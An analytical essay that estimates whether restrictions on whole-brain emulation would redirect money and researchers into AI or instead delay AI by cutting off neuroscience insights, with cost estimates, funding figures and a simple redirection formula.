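These prices are for a product that does not exist yet. A restriction today would mainly affect scientists, donors and grant-makers, and their response would depend on why they supported emulation.

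Schons came to the field because of AI risk, but he now gives other reasons for staying. He says researchers could try some experiments, for instance in mental health, on a model before running them on living subjects, and could test ideas about how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness. Schons argues that emulations are as easy to manipulate as other computer models and as realistic as real neural tissue, a combination that neither traditional neuroscience nor pure AI simulation offers. If a rule stopped a laboratory with these aims from running emulations, it would probably return to animal experiments, brain mapping or models of small circuits, because a bigger language model would not answer its questions.

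Much the same is true of money. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, published an estimate of what it would take to map a mouse brain. If a rule made such projects unattractive, a health charity would most likely fund other health research. People who hope to survive as uploads could support brain preservation or research on ageing instead. Neither would count as redirected effort in the sense used here.

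But Schons is only one researcher, and some supporters do have AI in mind. One is Randal Koene, a neuroscientist at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation. His paper *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024) builds on Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI is unusually likely to arrive this decade. Emulation and machine learning are alternatives for a supporter who wants a hedge, but a ban on emulation would not necessarily send that person's money to machine learning. People hedge because the main bet, here machine learning, might fail, and machine learning already has plenty of backers. A different hedge, such as neuromorphic AI, might appeal more.

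Supporters who care about AI safety may be the most likely to switch. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the host compared uploading alignment researchers with Superalignment, OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment scientist. Someone who could no longer work on uploading might well turn to automated alignment. They would then work with advanced AI systems, and some of that work might make the systems more capable as well as safer.

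People do move between the fields. In 2012 David Dalrymple, who later proposed the uploading plan, wrote a LessWrong post called *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*. His move was in the opposite direction from the one critics fear, but many of the same skills are useful in both fields. The argument from motive is therefore a better guide to where money would go than to where staff would go. A health charity's grants would stay in health research, but an engineer funded by them could take a job at an AI company.

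### Could distillation make emulations cheap?

Distillation, which trains a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system, could greatly reduce the computation an emulation needs. djbinder cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10^15 FLOP/s may be enough for the brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times less than the detailed model needs even after the savings above. About eight H100s could supply that for around $16 an hour. Emulated workers would then cost less than human professionals, and investors might start to see emulation as a rival to AI.

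To argue that emulations could compete on cost, someone would have to show that a distilled emulation can run on at least 40 to 200 times fewer chips than the original. That would only bring its cost down to the level of human wages. Matching a frontier model that runs on 8 to 16 chips would take a 1,250- to 2,500-fold reduction, and the emulation would have to do as much useful work as the model.

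The copy would also have to stay faithful for long enough to be worth employing. djbinder guesses that a network could learn to imitate a few seconds of an emulation's behaviour at reasonable cost. Capturing how a person's beliefs and memories change over months is much harder, because the original emulation may have to live through those months to produce the training data. In the central case, one subjective year of emulation would cost about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed. Engineers might need much less data if they could train a separate network on the activity of each brain region, but nobody knows whether the brain can be divided that way.

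Even if distillation succeeded, emulation might not compete with AI. djbinder expects purpose-built AI to remain cheaper, because a faithful copy would have the brain's inefficiencies, including much processing that abstract thought does not need. Engineers could remove that processing, but a network that reproduces only a brain's outputs is a simulation, not an emulation. A rule might then allow the distilled network but forbid the emulation used to train it. Collecting the training data would also put the emulation through years of subjective experience, which is exactly what supporters of such a rule want to prevent.

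### Would faster brain mapping change the picture?

AI tools are making connectomics much cheaper. Wellcome estimated that mapping the mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing, and would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough. He credits better expansion microscopy, protein labels from the nonprofit E11 Bio that make each neuron light up in a distinct colour, and PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research. Both totals are forecasts, but the estimated cost has fallen by a factor of 70 to 200 in under three years.

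Cheaper maps would bring the first emulation closer without making it cheaper to run. djbinder estimates that an optimised scan of a human brain would cost roughly $4 billion. The makers could spread that one-off cost over many copies, but each copy would still need its own 20,000 chips. Maps also don't show the rules by which synapses change, and nobody has fully worked out those rules for even one type of neuron. A critic who relies on progress in mapping would have to show that it also lowers the running cost or attracts people and money that would otherwise have gone into AI.

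The second possibility is more plausible. As mapping relies more on machine learning, it will probably employ more engineers whom AI companies would also like to hire. Whether a rule would push them out of mapping depends on its scope. If it restricted only running emulations, mapping would remain legal and most of them could keep their jobs.

### What if the field grows?

Very few people work on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report partly to attract more. If they succeed, today's headcount will be a poor guide to a ban's effect. An early ban would displace few current researchers, but it could turn away thousands of future ones, and some of them would choose AI instead.

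djbinder doubts that the field could grow quickly even with a billion dollars, because it takes years to train specialists and build laboratories. Fast growth would not be enough to revive the critics' argument in any case. The newcomers would have to be people who would otherwise have worked on AI, and there would have to be enough of them to matter to an AI industry that is growing too. If health funders paid for the expansion, it would mostly bring in biologists and doctors.

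Brain emulation would grow on the scale of the AI industry only if investors expected to make money from it. That would require emulated labour to look likely to sell, which again raises the problem of running costs. These investors would also be the most willing to move their money into AI after a ban. An early warning would be venture capital flowing into companies that promise emulated workers rather than brain maps or new drugs.

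## The case that emulation rules would slow AI instead

Copying a brain requires learning how its parts work, and AI developers could use that knowledge long before anyone completes a copy. Some people therefore expect an emulation rule to slow AI, because the delay from losing this knowledge (m₂) would outweigh any speed-up from effort redirected to AI.

### An old worry about brain research

More than a decade ago, a LessWrong commenter familiar with the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, reported that its staff and their colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute believed it would probably be safer for emulations to arrive before de novo AI. The commenter still doubted that speeding up emulation was the best use of money, because the scanning and neuroscience it needs might make powerful AI possible first, an idea the commenter credited to Shane Legg, a co-founder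 of DeepMind. In that case, faster scanning would mainly make AI arrive sooner and make neuromorphic designs more likely.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described this problem as a case of "technology coupling". Two technologies are coupled if work on one tends to lead to the other, either because the second requires the first or is an obvious next step. Promoting emulation might produce neuromorphic AI, so even someone who prefers emulation to de novo AI could have reason not to promote it.

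In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that people in his field, himself included, had usually thought emulation before AGI was desirable but unrealistic. One reason it seemed unrealistic was that people trying to emulate a brain would inevitably come to understand it along the way. Byrnes hoped that researchers would reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner.

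All three asked whether to speed up emulation. Their argument also supports a rule restricting it, provided the rule stops the research that AI developers would have learned from.

### The dangerous middle

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay evidently by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, develops the argument furthest. It centers on the *partial brain emulation*, which is anything on a computer that captures some of what makes human brains powerful but isn't a whole brain. A partial emulation doesn't have to speak or think, so a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count.

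The argument has four steps:

1. Progress will be gradual and uneven. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, and electrical signals are easier to measure than changes in gene activity over hours. Researchers will therefore be able to imitate many parts of the brain well before they can imitate all of it.
2. A system with only some of the human parts can still be capable. Developers can train a neural network to stand in for whatever is missing, and it is easier to find a component that works than to find the one that humans have.
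3. AI developers are better placed than emulation researchers to find uses for such components, and methods and staff move between laboratories.
4. Brain algorithms therefore reach AI before anyone has a faithful emulation.

Benson-Tilsen would welcome a finished emulation, but he considers it "quite bad" to solve only 5% to 95% of the problems on the way. He expects most projects that make real progress to end up in that range. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has a scale for progress towards emulation. Researchers have had the worm's complete wiring diagram for nearly four decades, with no visible benefit to AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and he thinks this is because emulation is hard and has not got far enough to offer much.

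One reader suggested emulating flies, then mice, then small primates, arguing that an emulated mouse would never turn into a runaway superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that somebody else could enlarge the mouse's emulated cortex and train it. The reader also noted that engineers can already inspect every activation in a language model and still have no theory of intelligence, so a neuron-by-neuron copy might teach them equally little. This is a good objection to the idea that scans reveal principles, but a weaker one to Benson-Tilsen's scenario, in which developers use the copied cortex as a component without understanding it.

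The cost of hardware is a bigger obstacle to that scenario. An emulated mouse cortex enlarged to human size would presumably need about as many chips as a human emulation. To compete with ordinary machine learning, someone would have to reduce the cortex to an efficient algorithm, which takes more understanding than copying it does.

Benson-Tilsen sees problems with two ways an emulation project might avoid the dangerous middle. One organisation could do all the research in secret, but he doubts this would work because the research is too large and would take too many years. A project could also leave out plasticity, but he expects such an emulation to resemble a person for perhaps thirty seconds rather than ten minutes, and to be about as useful as a language model.

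The same reader objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without any help from brain research, so a leak would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answered that the plan to use emulations for safety assumes that human brains can do something decisive that AI cannot. A project that reproduced this ability in a computer would also bring it within reach of AI developers. His answer is a problem for critics of emulation rules, because the abilities that would make a finished emulation valuable would also make a half-finished one useful to AI companies. If AI keeps improving, though, there will be fewer abilities that AI companies could gain this way.

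### Is the useful knowledge already public?

The most detailed reply in the comments appears to be from Byrnes. He weakly agreed that an unspecified project to emulate a human brain would probably do net harm. He disagreed about connectomics, for reasons relevant to what a rule would prevent.

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is the part AI developers would want. But neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, mapped a cubic millimetre of it and catalogued which genes each cell type uses. A map of the whole brain would mostly repeat, at greater expense, what small laboratories have already measured in one patch. It would also be a snapshot, which might in principle show what an animal knows but not how it learns something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing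 knowledge, so the part they could gain from is how animals learn.

Byrnes attributes the brain's innate drives to a "Steering Subsystem" of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. He says that a handful of laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take three centuries. Researchers could use a connectome to decide which groups to study first, though it would not explain compassion by itself.

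*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay by Marblestone and Payne for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a similar case. They note that existing maps of cortex omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Developers now train language models partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which shape outward behaviour. Marblestone and Payne hope that the brain's reward circuits would suggest better reward functions. Byrnes says he had some role in creating the essay, so it is not fully independent support for his argument.

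Byrnes argues that this knowledge would help alignment more than it would help capabilities. To build the kind of AGI he works on, developers need to know how to make a system pursue an objective well, but they hardly need to know what objective it should have. Companies will therefore not figure that out as a by-product of their ordinary work. Benson-Tilsen replies that research is probably safe if it avoids the core of how intelligence works, but probably useless too. He doubts that anyone can understand what a mind values without understanding how those values survive as it grows more capable.

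He also doubts that funders can tell safe projects from harmful ones. He thinks grant-makers have supported AI safety work that turned out to advance capabilities, and he compares them to used-car buyers who cannot tell which car is a good deal. Byrnes objects that this argument would rule out nearly all alignment research. They also weigh delay differently. Benson-Tilsen would give up very little time for a small chance of progress on alignment, while Byrnes accepts a small loss of time if the work is likely to teach something important.

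The same research might produce other useful knowledge. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the neuroscience behind emulation could lead to high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces, which might help with alignment long before emulations exist. A reviewer of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* adds that an AI system might infer human values by studying an emulation. So a rule that delayed AI by blocking brain research could also deprive developers of some of the knowledge they would need to use the delay well.

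If Byrnes is right about the cortex, a rule that stopped new mapping would do little to slow AI, because the relevant measurements are already published. A rule that stopped people from using those measurements to build working models of cortical learning could slow it more.

### How long a delay would be

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* contains the only explicit estimate of how much emulation research would speed up AI. In an appendix, djbinder estimates the effect of an extra $100 million of research by multiplying neuroscience's share of AI progress by $100 million as a fraction of a year's spending on the neuroscience that bears on computation. djbinder puts that spending at $1 billion to $2 billion.

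The central estimate is 3% × 7% = 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The memo's table labels this figure "per year of AI timeline", but its text says the length of the timeline cancels out. If the label were right, the speed-up would be 0.8 days with AGI one year away and 16 days with it twenty years away.

A short derivation settles the matter. Let T be the number of years until AGI, N the yearly spending on relevant neuroscience, f neuroscience's share of AI progress and S the one-off addition. Over the whole period neuroscience contributes f × T years' worth of progress, at a total cost of N × T. If the extra money is as productive as the rest, then

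speed-up = (f × T) × S / (N × T) = f × S / N

T cancels, so the text is right and the label is wrong. The units confirm this, because dividing dollars by dollars per year gives years. The label would be correct only if somebody spent an extra $100 million every year.

The effect changes sign if a rule removes money. Suppose a rule takes $30 million a year out of emulation research for five years, or $150 million in all. djbinder thinks funding specific to emulation is in the low tens of millions a year, so this would be most or all of it.

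| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Speed-up from adding $100 million | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |
| Delay from removing $150 million | 0.3 days | 1.1 days | 5.5 days |

In the central case m₂ is about 0.04 months, so redirected effort would only have to bring AGI forward by a little over a day to cancel it.

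The spending figure is less certain than it appears in the table. Elsewhere the memo repeats an estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues that the world spends about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience, and notes that Claude considered $2 billion to $4 billion more reasonable. If neuroscience's share is held at 3%, the delay is 3.3 days at $0.5 billion and 0.4 days at $4 billion, and neither changes the conclusion much.

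The assumption that every dollar of neuroscience is equally useful to AI matters more. Benson-Tilsen would reject it, because he expects emulation research to produce usable algorithms and most ordinary neuroscience not to. For restrictions on emulation to delay AGI by a month in the central case, emulation research would have to be about 26 times as useful to AI per dollar as the average for neuroscience. It would then account for more than half of neuroscience's contribution to AI while receiving about 2% of the money. This is possible for a field that aims directly at running brain algorithms on computers, but there is no sign of it yet.

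The possible delay also has an upper limit. Even if all of neuroscience's contribution to AI came from emulation research, a five-year rule could remove only five years of it. That would delay AI by about eight weeks if neuroscience provides 3% of AI progress, or six months if it provides 10%. Arguing for a longer delay requires assuming that neuroscience will soon matter far more to AI than djbinder assumes.

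### How much AI owes to neuroscience

djbinder reaches the 3% by sorting the main innovations in deep learning according to how much they owed to brain research. By a generous count, neuroscience gets about 20% of the credit over the field's whole history, 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. The average estimate is 3%, but djbinder considers zero the single most likely value.

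The artificial neuron is the most famous idea AI has taken from neuroscience. It goes back to a model of the nerve cell by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which the science historian Matthew Cobb calls "complete rubbish" as biology in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Engineers therefore got a useful idea from a wrong account of the brain. This is evidence that neuroscience can inspire AI, but poor evidence that more accurate data about brains would have helped.

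Later examples of the brain's influence on AI are less clear than they first appear. Convolutional networks, which became standard for recognising images, are the best case, but they apply the same connection weights at every position in an image, which real neurons do not do. Richard Sutton drew on behavioural psychology and mathematics to develop temporal-difference learning, in which a system updates its predictions by comparing each one with the next. Neuroscientists found a matching dopamine signal nearly a decade later. djbinder cites Samuel Gershman's argument that in such standard examples ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Much of the recent progress in AI came from better optimisers, cleaner data and more efficient training recipes, none of which is based on the brain.

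djbinder's other argument, from budgets, is less convincing. Computation-relevant neuroscience costs about 2% as much as AI research and development, and if it contributed much more than 2% of AI progress, companies would be foolish not to fund more of it. But neuroscientists publish their results. A company that can read them for nothing has little reason to pay, however useful they are.

Counts of past innovations are also a poor guide to a rare breakthrough. Suppose machine learning eventually stalls because it lacks something brains have. djbinder considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, which averages one year per decade, or 10%, the high case in the table. On this model, removing $150 million would lower the chance of the discovery by about 0.2 percentage points. The average delay would be about four days, but there would almost certainly be no delay,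 with a very small chance that AGI would arrive years later.

Byrnes would put the share higher. In an April 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he discussed why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. Someone who gave neuroscience half the credit for future progress, and thought emulation research was ten times as useful per dollar as the average, would expect the five-year rule to delay AGI by about six months. Almost all disagreement about m₂ comes from these two numbers.

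### The new brain-inspired laboratories

Some investors and donors now agree with Byrnes that AI has more to learn from the brain, although many of them welcome what he fears. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes Flourish's plan to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than language models. The round valued the company at $2.5 billion, and Bezos reportedly provided about a fifth of the money. Benson-Tilsen quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who wants to collect data at several scales to find the brain's "core algorithm".

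The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, has made a longer commitment, promising more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain represents faces and objects (Astera, 2025). *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced more than $1 billion in additional funding over a decade for brain-inspired AGI, led by George, who came from Google DeepMind. Astera's *Neuro-AI* justifies the funding on the grounds that today's models are uneven in ability and far less efficient than a brain.

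These sums are evidence of what funders hope for, but neither organisation has yet shown that brain data produce better AI. Astera's two programmes come to about $160 million a year. If Flourish spent its money over five years, the two organisations would together spend about $260 million a year, well under 1% of the $100 billion to $200 billion that djbinder estimates the world spends on AI research and development. The laboratories therefore justify allowing for values above 3%, but not making 10% the central estimate.

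Flourish and Astera could make emulation research more useful to AI. In the past, few engineers were ready to apply new findings about cortical learning. Both now employ people to do this, so a published result is more likely to end up in an AI system than it was five years ago.

But they also make emulation research easier to replace. If Flourish finds the algorithm from its own data, a rule that closed a separate emulation project would not have kept the algorithm from AI developers. Benson-Tilsen concedes that once such a group had found the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project might add little further danger, and racing to finish one might even be worthwhile.

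### What a rule would have to cover

The delay therefore depends on whether a rule covers these laboratories. A ban on running whole-brain models would leave both free to study the brain and build AI from what they learned.

Metzinger's moratorium might go further and cover Astera's neuroscience programme, which costs about $60 million a year. Astera hypothesises that consciousness is the process by which the brain builds stable symbols and combines them into a model of reality, and it wants the principles it finds to guide AI world models. If the hypothesis is correct, a system built on those principles might be conscious, and Astera could hardly claim that it had not known of the risk. Covering the programme would triple the money removed in the earlier example and raise the central delay to about three and a half days. Blocking Astera's AGI work as well would slow neuromorphic AI more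 directly, though its engineers might then move to ordinary machine learning.

Health charities would probably keep some of the displaced money in neuroscience, where it could be just as useful to AI. If two thirds of the $150 million stayed in neuroscience relevant to computation, the central estimate of the delay would fall from 1.1 days to about 0.4.

A long rule could matter more than a short one. Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one will follow in the late 2040s at the earliest. A five-year rule that began now would mostly prevent preparatory work, while a moratorium until 2050 would cover most of the period in which Benson-Tilsen expects partial emulations to become dangerous. At today's level of funding, djbinder's method gives a total delay of only five or six days for that moratorium,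 but it assumes that AI developers would learn no more from a dollar spent on a nearly finished mouse brain than from a dollar spent today. If that assumption is wrong, and AGI has not arrived by the late 2030s, the moratorium could delay AGI by much longer.

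## How much money, staff and computing power could move

An emulation rule would probably redirect about $4 million a year and some 70 people to de novo AI. Both figures are rough. They come from multiplying four factors:

A = W × c × l × m

W is the effort that goes into emulation, measured in dollars a year, people or chips. The rule covers a share c of that effort. A share l of the covered effort leaves the field, while the rest adapts to the rule or moves to a country without one. A share m of the effort that leaves goes into advancing AI. The effort redirected to AI is therefore A = W × c × l × m.

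The central case takes W as $30 million and 500 people, c as 0.8, l as 0.6 and m as 0.3:

money: $30 million × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ $4.3 million a year

staff: 500 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 72 people

W comes from published estimates, but c, l and m are assumptions, and better evidence could easily change any of them by half. The money result is an amount per year for as long as the rule is in force, while the staff result counts people who each change jobs once. The two can't be added together, because an AI company that hired the 72 people would pay them from its own budget.

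### How much money emulation receives

Besides the estimate of low tens of millions of dollars a year, djbinder's memo assumes total spending of $100 million over the next three years, or about $33 million a year. A fair starting point is therefore $30 million a year.

The figure depends heavily on how much connectomics it includes. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, which divides $150 million among 11 projects over five years. According to Asimov Press, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. At $30 million a year, the programme costs as much as the whole of W, but most of its scientists would call themselves neuroscientists rather than brain emulators.

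Newer projects are just as hard to classify. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) is about Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. He now wants to use the same fast imaging across biology. Spread over five years, $19 million would add about $4 million a year to connectomics, but little of that would go to emulation. Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). If the twin reproduces only the brain's outputs, it is a simulation, and an emulation rule might not apply to it.

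Little private money goes specifically to brain emulation. Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to build complete digital copies of brains, raised a $3.5 million seed round led by Protocol Labs, according to its investor Untapped Ventures. That is less than 1% of what the brain-inspired AI company Flourish reportedly raised.

Either the money estimate or the staff estimate seems to be off. If 500 people shared $30 million, each would have $60,000 a year for salary, equipment and everything else. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, budgets $150,000 a year for each employee of a connectomics project. At that rate, 500 full-time staff would cost $75 million a year, excluding equipment. Probably many of the 500 work on emulation part-time, or draw salaries from universities and general neuroscience grants. Either way, $75 million is a reasonable upper value for W.

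### How much neuroscience as a whole receives

A very broad rule might cover not only emulation but all neuroscience that studies how the brain computes. The totals for this work in djbinder's memo range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year.

The lowest figure, $0.5 billion a year, comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who give no source. They describe it as the worldwide average for basic neuroscience over the past 20 years, so it is not an estimate of current spending. Schons writes in his guide that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. The two figures are compatible if spending grew quickly. Twenty years at $0.5 billion a year is $10 billion in total. If $8 billion of that was spent in the second decade, $2 billion was spent in the first, and the yearly average rose from $0.2 billion to $0.8 billion.

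Even $0.8 billion looks low next to government budgets. The BRAIN Initiative, a US programme that funds neuroscience and its tools, had $680 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. According to EBRAINS's *EBRA releases Mapping Report*, European funders gave about €500 million a year to brain research between 2007 and 2019, although that total includes medical projects. Neither figure includes funding from Asia, private charities or the ordinary grants that pay for most university laboratories.

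A current total of $1 billion to $2 billion is therefore more believable than $0.5 billion, and $4 billion is possible under a generous definition. The broad case below uses $2 billion.

### How many people work on emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the aims of emulation. They think the total is probably still below 5,000 when everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software is included. Their shorter summary says everyone who focuses specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room, which sounds more like 100 people than 500.

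The membership of the main projects fits the larger number better. Schons counts about 125 contributors to OpenWorm after a decade of work on a digital worm, about 100 names in the MICrONS consortium, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and about 300 members of the FlyWire consortium, which mapped the fruit fly connectome. The total, about 525, counts some people more than once and includes others who have left, as well as many FlyWire members who traced neurons without any interest in emulating a fly. It omits laboratories that work on zebrafish or on large simulations.

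The headcount can also be checked against funding, since $30 million would pay for at most 200 full-time staff at $150,000 each. So 500 is a sensible upper figure for the number of people whose work an emulation rule would directly affect, but the full-time equivalent may be nearer 200. With 200 people, the formula gives 29 moving to AI instead of 72.

### How large AI is by comparison

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, published after the companies' first-quarter results. The increase alone, about $315 billion, is roughly 10,000 times the yearly budget for brain emulation.

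Capital spending exaggerates the contrast because much of it pays for data centres that serve existing customers, so research budgets are a fairer comparison. djbinder puts AI research and development at $100 billion to $200 billion a year. The $4.3 million is 0.003% of the middle of that range, and the share would be 0.02% if all emulation funding moved.

Staff numbers are much less lopsided, but the AI side is harder to count. Companies publish total headcounts, which include sales and support staff, and they disagree about who is a researcher. The number of researchers can be estimated roughly from spending. If a tenth of the $100 billion to $200 billion goes to research staff, with most of the rest going to chips, and each researcher costs $1 million a year, there would be 10,000 to 20,000 researchers. If staff took a fifth of the budget and cost an average of $500,000 each, there would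 be 40,000 to 80,000, which is closer to a count of everyone doing serious AI research in industry.

If we assume there are 15,000 frontier AI researchers, 72 newcomers would increase their number by about 0.5%. That is about 160 times the percentage increase the same rule would bring in AI funding. The gap arises because emulation research spends little per person, whereas AI companies spend far more on a researcher's experiments than on the researcher's salary. The best argument that a rule could noticeably strengthen AI is therefore about staff, but it would need evidence that AI companies are limited more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of chips.

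### What share would a rule cover?

The value of c depends on which step of the work the rule forbids. Schons has drawn up a budget for emulating an insect-sized brain, which shows how much difference this makes:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One connectome with molecular labels | $1 million |
| Recordings of 50 whole brains | $25 million |
| Connectomes of the recorded brains | $50 million |
| Virtual body and experiments on neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) | $10 million |
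| Computer hardware | negligible |
| Reserve | $15 million |

Three quarters of the budget pays for recording and mapping. A ban only on running the finished model would directly cover perhaps a tenth of the budget, so c would be about 0.1. The researchers could still collect the data, and other neuroscientists would want it.

However, a funder who wanted a running emulation of a fly brain might see no point in paying for only the data. The ban would then stop the whole project, even though it prohibited only one step. This is the main reason the central value is as high as 0.8. That value suits a rule that forbids emulation as a goal and a field whose funders care about that goal. It would be too high for the many laboratories that map brains for other reasons.

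Limited geographic coverage also lowers c. Fudan University in Shanghai ran the largest simulation of a human-sized brain, and Chinese researchers also built BAAIWorm, one of the leading worm models. A rule in the United States alone would not cover either project. The central value is therefore based on the assumption that most countries with active emulation research adopt the rule. This assumption raises c, which favours the worry that effort would be redirected.

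### How many researchers would leave?

Scientists are reluctant to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used NIH data to estimate how researchers respond to the agency's grants for particular subjects. Getting a scientist to shift even slightly from their existing work took a substantial amount of money.

Myers studied researchers who could stay where they were, which a ban would prevent. His result still helps predict where they would go. If small moves are expensive, a researcher who has to move will look for the nearest permitted topic. Someone who images synapses would do more imaging, perhaps in a project like Bock's. Someone who models a fly's whole brain may model one of its circuits instead. Both would have adapted instead of leaving, so Myers's evidence supports a lower l.

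However, US funding for gun violence research collapsed under a restriction that did not forbid the research. If university lawyers and grant officers similarly avoided anything close to emulation, nearby topics would lose support too, and l could be well above 0.6.

Recent cuts to American neuroscience might eventually show where researchers go when funding falls. The NIH awarded 37% fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025 than in past years, according to a headline in The Transmitter's *Funding and policy*. The BRAIN Initiative's budget had already fallen from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024, and it fell to $321 million in 2025. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* found deep anxiety among neuroscientists about the effects of the cuts, but that doesn't show how many left, and good data on where they went will take time. A useful study would follow applicants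 who narrowly missed a grant and record where they worked two or three years later.

Between 2023 and 2025, the BRAIN Initiative's annual budget fell by $359 million, about 12 times the entire budget for brain emulation. If supporting one researcher, including equipment and overheads, takes about $400,000 a year, the lost money had supported about 900 people. With l at 0.6 and m at 0.3, about 160 of them would end up advancing AI, more than twice as many as in the central case for a rule restricting emulation.

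### How many leavers would work on AI?

The central value of 0.3 for m makes more sense for staff than for money, and it hides large differences between people. Emulation employs chemists who expand brain tissue, microscopists, surgeons who implant electrodes, and programmers who trace neurons or fit models. An AI company has obvious uses only for the last group. Suppose 35% of the field are programmers and modellers, and 60% of those who leave go into AI. Of the remaining 65%, perhaps 10% do. The average is then

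0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.1 ≈ 0.28

which is close to 0.3. Each input is a guess, though the calculation shows what a higher value would require. For m to reach 0.6, nearly every programmer and about 40% of the laboratory staff would have to switch.

Some staff could move to AI without changing employers. Google Research built PATHFINDER, the neuron-tracing tool, and has worked with Harvard and the Janelia research campus on a zebrafish dataset that combines recordings with wiring. If a rule ended that work, Google could assign the same engineers to AI the following week, while a microscopist at Harvard would need a new career. The value of m therefore depends a good deal on what share of the field's staff AI companies already employ.

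An m of 0.3 is probably too high for money, because health charities and government agencies would keep most of their grants in other research, and emulation receives little venture capital that could be redirected. If m for money is 0.05, redirected funding falls from $4.3 million to about $0.7 million a year.

Even an accurate count of the people who move from brain emulation to AI overstates what AI gains. When an AI company has a fixed number of vacancies, a neuroscientist who fills one displaces another applicant, so AI gains only the difference in ability between the two. The neuroscientist also needs time to learn the work. Each person who moves would add close to one person to AI's workforce only if companies had more vacancies than good applicants.

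The strongest objection to estimating by headcount is that researchers are not interchangeable. One person with an unusual idea can matter more than a hundred competent engineers. But this is also true of the people an emulation project might hire away from AI. Unless there is reason to think that exceptional people are more common in emulation than among other recruits, the objection makes the estimate more uncertain but not larger.

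### People who never enter the field

The formula leaves out the students whom a long-lasting rule would turn away. They have no laboratory or reputation to give up, so l is 1 for them, and m may be higher because many have not yet specialised.

Suppose the field would have doubled over ten years, from 500 people to 1,000. If the rule covers 80% of the places that the 500 newcomers would have taken, and half of those people go into AI instead, it redirects

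500 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 200 people

That is nearly three times the number of existing staff who move. But the doubling is only an illustration, and the redirected students would join a growing industry over a decade, at 20 a year.

Large mapping projects could make emulation look much bigger without adding many potential AI researchers. Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse connectome implied about 100,000 person-years of labour, mostly to correct errors in traced neurons. That would have employed almost 6,000 people for 17 years. Google's tool may make the correction about 84 times faster, cutting the work to some 1,200 person-years. djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would need 1,000 to 2,000 people to process tissue. Few of the people who correct traces or process tissue could go on to design neural networks. If the field grew mainly by hiring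 them, W would rise and m would fall, so their product might barely change.

### Computing power

Brain emulation currently uses very little computing power. According to Schons, a modern laptop can run a model of an insect's brain. Asimov Press reports that the simplest possible model of a mouse brain needs about 20 graphics chips (GPUs).

The exception is the Fudan simulation, which ran on 14,000 GPUs. It covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of real speed, so the run lasted about ten hours and used 140,000 GPU-hours. djbinder, relying on projections from the *AI 2027* forecast, expects the world's AI computing capacity to equal about 40 million H100 chips by the end of 2026. That hardware would deliver 140,000 chip-hours in about 13 seconds.

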